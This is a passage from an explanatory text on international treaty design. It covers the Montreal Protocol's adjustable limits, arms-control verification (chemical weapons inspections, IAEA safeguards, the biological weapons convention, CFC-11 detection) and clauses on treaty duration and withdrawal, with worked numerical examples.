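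### What COP31 left undecided

Common rules on the form of pledges, such as expressing targets in tonnes, would make this easier to spot. Governments have been discussing such rules for years under the heading of "features" of NDCs.

They discussed them again at COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, but failed to agree. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the item will pass automatically to the next session. The same happened to a work programme on cutting emissions faster and to talks on how the conferences take decisions.

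The conference also failed to adopt its main political statement, the Antalya Pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. But Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, put most of the blame on the European Union, which had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Governments had agreed on such a transition in 2023, as part of the first stocktake, but could not agree to restate it in 2026.

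Ministers opened the second stocktake in Antalya on 18 November. Roychowdhury (2026) reports in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* that countries accept that the world is off track but disagree about who should pay to change that. Because the stocktake assesses only collective progress, it will not settle which countries should do more.

Governments are also arguing over the evidence the 2028 global stocktake will use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, is preparing its seventh assessment. The European Union and dozens of other governments want the reports before the stocktake ends in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, China and India are among those that prefer a 2029 timetable, according to EconoTimes' *EU Presses for IPCC Reports Before 2028 Global Stocktake* (2026). If the reports come in 2029, the stocktake, which is meant to guide the pledges due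 in 2030, may have to rely on the IPCC's previous assessment, whose emissions scenarios UNEP already considers outdated.

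## Schedules that can be tightened: the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, can tighten a legal limit for everyone at once, by vote if necessary, whereas the Paris Agreement leaves each government to strengthen its own pledge. Within five years, the Montreal parties had turned a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, into a complete phase-out.

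CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the surface from harmful solar radiation.

### From a half cut to a phase-out

The original limits were cautious. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, developed countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it in two steps. The parties could even cancel the second step by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for two-thirds of consumption. Instead, at meetings in London and Copenhagen, they replaced the two steps with deeper cuts leading to a phase-out:

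| Agreed at | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20 per cent from mid-1993, 50 per cent from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Freeze until the end of 1994, 50 per cent from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997, 100 per cent from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from 1994, 100 per cent from 1996 |

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the 1987 schedule would only have slowed their build-up.

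The limits apply to production and to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, giving CFC-12 a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8. Suppose Arland used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its starting level is 10,000 + 0.8 × 5,000, or 14,000 weighted tonnes, and a 50 per cent cut lowers it to 7,000. Arland can choose how to divide the cut between the two chemicals. If CFC-113 is harder to replace, Arland can keep using all 5,000 tonnes, which count as 4,000, and cut CFC-12 to 3,000.

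In 1987 nobody knew how soon industry could replace CFCs in most of their uses, so an adjustable limit was valuable. Suppose that going from a half cut to a phase-out brings benefits of 100 and costs either 20 if good substitutes appear or 200 if they don't, with equal odds. A fixed phase-out costs 110 on average, more than the benefits, so negotiators settle for the half cut. If they can tighten the limit later, they phase out CFCs only in the good case, and their expected gain is half of 80, or 40. To get that gain, they need reliable advice on whether the substitutes work and a quick way to act on it.

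### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the protocol sets out the procedure. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The secretariat must circulate any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it. As *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* notes, it normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice.

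The 1987 version also required the majority to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave most of the influence to rich countries. An amendment agreed in London, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. If 80 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 80 votes in total, including at least 41 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. The developing countries therefore can't impose a limit on the rest, even though they hold two-thirds of the votes.

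So far the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped them agree, because a government that objects alone knows the others can proceed without it. At a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the same government could block the outcome.

An adjustment can be as small as a change to one number. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the limit on HCFCs, which industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". Each developed country's limit was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus that percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country with weighted consumption of 5,000 tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, the limit fell from 8,100 to 7,800 tonnes. The meeting adopted the change in December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption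 of Adjustments* (1996) gave notice that it would take effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, about eight months after adoption, compared with eight years for the Kyoto amendment.

The article refers to "adjustments and reductions", so it does not rule out loosening a limit. It lets the parties change the rules quickly but, unlike a ratchet, doesn't fix the direction of change. The limits on CFCs became stricter because the parties kept choosing to tighten them.

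### Amendments and the Kigali test

Governments can use an adjustment only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They used both at the London meeting in June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect for all parties in March 1991. The amendment, which added more chemicals and created a fund for developing countries, entered into force in August 1992.

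The most recent amendment covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to phase them down. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026. The other 23 still had no obligation to cut HFCs, whereas an adjustment would have bound all 198 within months.

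The amendment gives groups of countries different schedules:

| Group | Limits begin | Final cut from the group's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| Ten other developing countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. Without the amendment, emissions were projected to nearly triple between 2020 and 2050. The secretariat reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. But the production and consumption figures come from governments themselves, and for one of the gases, HFC-23, atmospheric measurements do not match what governments report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties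 only encouraged one another to share data on the discrepancy and asked for more scientific analysis (Ozone Secretariat).

### Trade limits, money and exemptions

Voting rules do not help if states stay out of the treaty. Article 4 discourages this by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties, and from 1993 CFC exports to them. They later stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

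Trade restrictions become more effective as membership grows. Suppose Arland saves 20 by staying out of the treaty but loses 0.5 for every member state that closes its market. With 30 members, it loses 15 and is better off outside, but once there are more than 40, it is better off joining. In Harstad's model of membership, described earlier, the incentive to leave grows with the size of the coalition. Trade restrictions can reverse this, so that each new member gives the states still outside more reason to join.

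A threat to close markets would have been hard to defend if poor countries could not afford to comply. The protocol therefore let developing countries delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. Under the later schedules, they had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. The Multilateral Fund, created at the London meeting, pays the agreed extra costs of switching, for example when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after countries had agreed on the fund.

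The fund's donors renegotiate their contributions every three years, so developing countries cannot be sure of future support when they accept a long schedule. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but it covers 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. Developing countries have some protection, since Article 5 acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on this support. A country that cannot comply because support is inadequate can ask the parties to decide what to do.

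The compliance procedure also begins with help. A country that expects to miss a limit can report itself. A committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response, usually a plan with dated steps. The parties can then offer technical or financial help, issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not end CFC production on time. The parties linked aid to a plan for closing the factories and restricted Russia's exports, and Russia stopped production in 2000. The procedure is still in regular use. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that governments adopted nine decisions the committee had proposed at their November 2025 meeting.

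Exemptions made a full phase-out easier to accept. After the 1996 deadline, a developed country could still obtain CFCs for products such as some asthma inhalers, if the use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The parties decided on each request after expert review. A few uses of other chemicals remain hard to phase out. In July 2026, governments were still discussing halon 1301, a fire suppressant used in civil aircraft (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)).

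The exclusion for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, is much broader. The treaty leaves them out of its production limits because, in principle, none of the chemical escapes. But the 2022 scientific assessment found higher emissions than expected from chemicals still used as feedstocks, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments tried but failed to agree on a response in November 2025.

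### The ozone layer in 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count, but the ozone layer will take much longer to recover. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The amount of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

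Those dates come from the 2022 assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Emissions from feedstocks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

Year-to-year changes in the ozone hole that forms over Antarctica each spring are a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO (2026)). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and says recovery later this century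 is still on track. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

If the treaty had set limits on the size of the ozone hole, governments would have appeared to succeed in 2025 and fail in 2026 without changing anything they did. It instead limited the tonnes of CFCs produced, which governments can control, and other states could judge compliance in 1996, seventy years before the Antarctic ozone layer is due to recover.

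### How far the success transfers

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls the protocol "the most effective environmental treaty in history" in an analysis quoted by IISD. Many people therefore see it as a model for other problems, but governments were working under unusually good conditions.

A few chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whose factories had to change. The companies could also hope to sell the substitutes. Leading states stood to gain even without much help from others. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, about $21 billion and bring it trillions of dollars in benefits, mainly from avoided skin cancers. The benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if the country had acted alone.

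New science also contributed to the tightening. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and linked it firmly to CFCs soon after the treaty was signed. Benveniste and colleagues count new scientific results among the main drivers of environmental co-ordination, along with converging domestic policies and outside inducement or coercion. On this view, by 1990 governments would have wanted deeper cuts in CFCs under almost any treaty.

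The adjustment procedure still made the schedules faster to tighten. Once governments wanted deeper cuts, the London and Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties within eight to ten months. Without the procedure, each change would have needed ratification and could have taken effect more slowly, as the London amendment did.

The design probably also helped to bring in every country, although the effect of the fund is hard to separate from that of the trade restrictions because China and India joined when both were expected. The prospect of substitutes made the limits acceptable, but binding limits with trade restrictions also meant that any company that developed substitutes could expect a worldwide market.

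HFCs partly test the same design on a climate problem. Early results are good, but HFCs involve much the same industry, officials and fund as the earlier phase-outs. The Ozone Secretariat explains that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many of their uses. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users, and replacing them means rebuilding whole energy systems.

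Higher stakes also make the voting procedure harder to accept. Suppose joining a treaty is worth 10 to Arland, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a majority will later impose a stricter limit. If the stricter limit would reduce the value of membership by 20, joining is still worth 6 on average. If it would reduce the value by 60, joining is worth −2 on average, and Arland stays out. The ozone parties reduced this risk by requiring majorities in both groups and by allowing votes only on chemicals that the treaty already covered. A treaty on AI could use adjustable limits too, but its parties would first have to agree on a measure that stays meaningful as the technology changes.

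## Monitoring and verification

A treaty limit has little effect if the parties cannot tell who is complying with it. They find out through monitoring (collecting information) and verification (using that information to judge compliance). Enforcement is a further step, in which other states penalize a party they have found in breach.

Monitoring can happen without verification, and verification without enforcement. Suppose a treaty limits production of a solvent, and a measuring station on a remote island finds more of it in the air than all the parties together report emitting. This is monitoring without verification, because the solvent could have come from any of a dozen countries. Inspectors then visit a plant in one of them, Arland, and find that it makes 7,000 tonnes a year when the limit is 5,000. They have verified a breach, but Arland may still go unpunished if the treaty has no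 penalties or if Arland's allies block them.

A verification system is meant to find a breach early enough for others to respond. Suppose Arland would need twelve months to turn civilian material into a weapon (its breakout time), and other governments would need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors must then discover the breach within eight months. Faster detection also makes cheating less tempting, as in the earlier repeated game.

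Treaties on weapons and on the ozone layer approach this task in very different ways:

| Treaty | What is counted | Who looks | How intrusive | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, weapons plants and certain chemicals | About 100 international inspectors | Visits to military and industrial sites | Declared stocks destroyed, but a hidden Syrian arsenal came to light only after a change of government |
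| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | International inspectors, with cameras and seals | Regular visits to declared plants, and wider access in many states | False declarations in North Korea, but not Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody, although governments exchange reports | No inspections | Little, and a defector exposed the Soviet programme |
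| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | Reported tonnes, and gas in the air | Governments, and scientists working independently | Air sampling from a distance | Unreported production |

### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each party declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian factories that handle chemicals of concern. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 11 were at plants handling the most dangerous group of chemicals, and 130 were at ordinary chemical plants that could be put to other uses.

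These routine inspections are co-operative. The American Chemical Society explains that the teams verify what a government has declared. The inspections can reveal a false entry in a declaration but are unlikely to find a site that the government left out.

The treaty gave countries until April 2007 to destroy their declared weapons and allowed extensions of up to five years. Albania missed the first deadline, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, received the full extension but missed the 2012 deadline too. The other parties let them continue on condition that they set new completion dates and reported more often. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that this was the last weapon in the parties' declared stocks.

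The world reached its long-term target of destroying all declared chemical weapons stockpiles eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors monitored the destruction throughout, so other governments could distinguish slow progress from cheating, which probably made the delay easier to accept. Japan has still not finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far.

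The treaty allows any party that suspects another of hiding weapons to request a challenge inspection of any site in that party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW sends the inspectors, and the accused government may not refuse them. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The treaty requires the team to arrive "in the minimum time possible". No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first five years.

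### Syria's hidden arsenal

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW verified that all 27 production facilities and all the chemicals Syria declared were destroyed. But inspectors found so many gaps in the declaration that they could never confirm it was complete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues reported since 2014.

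Meanwhile the attacks continued. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, recounts a government sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, and reports that the United States answered both with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that in 2018 the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

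In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several of the 2017 chemical attacks. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had withheld. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, a sanction that Newsday reports no member had faced before. The suspension did not persuade the government to reveal the weapons.

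Inspectors gained proper access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type of rocket used in Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now thinks more than 100 others may have been involved.

Even a co-operative government may be unable to account for everything. Inspectors had arranged to examine 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo in January 2026, but found them gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had ended up in a local scrapyard a month earlier.

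The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that 19 of the 26 issues were still open, although the 2021 decision had made resolving them a condition for restoring those rights. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

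The OPCW's inspectors raised doubts about Syria's declaration early on, but it took them 12 years to prove what was missing. Verification worked well for the weapons Syria declared, but finding undeclared weapons depended on access that the government could obstruct.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, to civilian nuclear material. IAEA (2022) explains that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all such material. At each plant, inspectors check a balance, usually once a year:

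material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 220 kg. If inspectors measure 212 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. This amount allows for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

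Plutonium that seems to be missing from a plant may be only a measurement error, which is a serious problem at large plants. Suppose a plant processes 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and its plutonium balance has a standard error of 0.5 per cent, or 10 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it were about 33 kg or more, enough for four weapons. At a plant that processes 100 kg with the same percentage error, they would have the same chance of detecting a diversion of less than 2 kg. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

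Inspectors also have timeliness goals. The IAEA defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. But converting plutonium metal into components may take only seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still discover the diversion after the components were made.

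Before 1991, safeguards concentrated on material that governments had declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at that site. Nothing in the accounts for declared material had indicated the programme. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in safeguards to the years after 1991.

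One change was to take samples that could reveal undeclared work. In 1992 samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors much broader access. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to test for particles of enriched uranium.

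The protocol also changes what the IAEA can conclude. By 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, which is also what it had concluded about Iraq before 1991.

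### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions but never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council. The scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Russian President Boris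 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not detect cheating and could expose military and commercial secrets, and the negotiations collapsed.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report by the end of August 2026. The rest includes some of the hardest questions. Delegates still disagree over export controls on biological materials and equipment, and the United States has questioned whether verification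 arrangements should be legally binding. The draft requires consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected to parts of it.

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties will consider its report at their review conference in 2027. If agreed, the draft would set up another working group to continue discussing verification, but it would not create an inspection system. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

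CBW Events still gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. A ban can discourage governments from pursuing a weapon by making it illegitimate, even if nobody checks compliance. But the Soviet Union kept a large programme hidden under such a ban, so the apparent lack of programmes today is weak evidence of compliance.

### CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each chemical they produce. They reported ending production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by the start of 2010. Scientists can check such reports against measurements of the gas that two research networks take at 13 remote sites around the world (NOAA, *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature*, 2021).

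The method is like working out how fast a tap is running from changes in the water level of a leaking bath. Suppose, in round numbers, that the air contains 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and that sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, factories and old products must have emitted 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by 30,000 tonnes, they must have emitted 70,000.

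After 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the air began to fall more slowly, when it should have been falling faster. Researchers reported in 2018 that emissions had risen and that someone was probably making the gas again. They traced it to its source by combining wind data with measurements of polluted air from two stations in East Asia. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because the network has too few stations.

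Campaigners and journalists then found foam manufacturers in China using CFC-11. According to idw, a German science news service, Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. Their inspectors had found only small amounts of the chemical compared with what the air measurements implied, but emissions fell sharply:

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
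|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Estimates of global CFC-11 emissions are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes in either direction, but the changes between periods are more certain. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline in 2018 and 2019 (*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, 2021). Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the pandemic closed factories in 2020, which supports this explanation.

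Detection took about five years. During that time, factories may have made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, much of it now trapped in foam that will leak for decades. Even so, Montzka and colleagues expect the episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere if the decline continues. A five-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but monitoring that slow would be useless for plutonium that a state could turn into a weapon within weeks.

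### When breaches are easier to find

Verification is easier when the prohibited activity needs something scarce. Plutonium comes from reactors, and a state needs special plants to separate it, so inspectors know roughly where to look and can measure the material in kilograms. Large objects are also easier to monitor. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and looks to past treaties for lessons about AI.

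An activity that leaves traces can be detected without the co-operation of the state responsible. CFC-11 spreads throughout the atmosphere and stays there for decades. Uranium particles can remain on a wall long after the equipment is gone.

Biological weapons have few of these features. A state can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample, so no amount is small enough to ignore. Much of the early research is cheap. It is also dual-use, so the researchers' plans may be the only evidence of whether it is meant for vaccines or weapons.

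Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. An army needs factories, bunkers and thousands of munitions to wage chemical warfare, but killing one person takes very little. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Routine factory inspections would be very unlikely to detect the few milligrams needed for such a killing.

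Verification depends on how much checking governments choose to accept, as well as on technical features. In 2001, governments could have created a modest inspection system for biological weapons but did not. The IAEA had the technology to take samples before 1991, but did not use it to search for undeclared nuclear work until the discovery of such work in Iraq embarrassed it.

### Why states do not accuse each other

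Challenge inspections have gone unused partly because the state that requests one risks losing trade and goodwill, while all parties share the benefit. Suppose that exposing a breach is worth 4 to each of a treaty's 60 parties, and that an inspection has an even chance of exposing one. A request is then worth 2 to each party and 120 to all of them. If the requesting state would lose 10 in trade and goodwill, it will not make the request, even though the parties as a group would gain 110.

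An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the suspected breach. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim they cleared it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not invoke formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Russia, for example, protected Syria.

International staff cannot always act without a request from a state. After reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's head told governments in March 2026 that the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations. At that point, no state had submitted a sufficiently substantiated request.

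Treaties can keep checks from seeming like accusations by making them routine. If a factory is inspected because its turn has come, its operators have no reason to feel accused. Inspectors can also choose sites at random, or visit whenever a measurement crosses a limit agreed in advance. In the CFC-11 case, scientists published their measurements without any government having to accuse China first.

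Treaties with many parties are more likely to use neutral inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international body 47 per cent of the time. These inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The figures describe what states agreed to and do not show which arrangement caught more breaches.

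### Protecting secrets during inspections

Governments and companies often object that intrusive inspections expose secrets. An inspector looking for nerve agents might see an unrelated weapon or a valuable manufacturing process. The United States raised this objection, among others, to the biological weapons protocol.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects confidential information through managed access, which lets the host country limit what inspectors see as long as they can still resolve the suspicion that prompted the inspection. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that chemical tests show only whether a listed substance is present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

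The host can also let inspectors enter a limited number of buildings chosen at random. Suppose a base has 50 similar buildings and inspectors may enter ten. If the host has hidden weapons in only one building, the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding them. If the weapons fill five buildings, the chance rises to about 69 per cent. Most of the base stays private, but the host would take a serious risk by hiding a large stock there.

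Managed access also takes time to negotiate. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site during that time, but they might still miss a small sample, and a laboratory could destroy a culture without moving anything.

Inspection works best when the question is narrow, such as whether a tank contains sarin. Inspectors can find out with a chemical test that does not reveal how the factory works. To learn why a laboratory is altering a virus, they may have to read its research plans, which the laboratory wants to keep secret.

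## Duration, withdrawal and the claims of later generations

Verification makes cheating harder, but a government that wants to escape a limit may be able to leave the treaty lawfully or wait for it to expire. How easily it can do either depends on the treaty's terms on duration and withdrawal.

### Terms, exits and reopenings

Negotiators can combine several devices:

| Device | How it works | Example |
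|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The whole treaty ends on a set date unless the parties renew it | New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia |
| Indefinite term | The treaty has no end date, though a party may be able to leave | The 1997 landmine ban |
| Sunset | One rule lapses on a set date while others continue | Some enrichment limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal |
| Scheduled reopening | From a set date, the parties can reconsider a rule by a special procedure, but it stays in force meanwhile | The Antarctic mining ban, from 2048 |
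| Escape clause | A party can suspend an obligation for a time without leaving | World Trade Organization rules on sudden surges of imports |
| Notice period | A departing party must keep complying for a set time after announcing its exit | One year under the Paris Agreement |

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied duration, withdrawal and escape provisions in 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent an escape clause. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the typical agreement has a limited term. Just over half of environmental agreements and over 80 per cent of economic agreements have one.

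*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that a time limit can make a promise more credible than permanence would when states do not know how the benefits of an agreement will change. A state that might do badly out of a permanent agreement may refuse to join, or may join and break it later.

Suppose an agreement would be worth 4 a year to Arland for ten years. After that, it would be worth either 10 a year or −20 a year, with equal odds, depending on how markets develop. Over twenty years, a permanent agreement would be worth an average of −10 (40 from the first decade and −50 from the second), so Arland stays out. A ten-year agreement is worth 40, and when it ends the parties can negotiate new terms that suit the market at that time.

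A fixed term without a right to leave commits every party until a known date. Under a permanent agreement with a withdrawal clause, a country could leave after ten years, but it could also leave after two, so its partners could not rely on it to stay.

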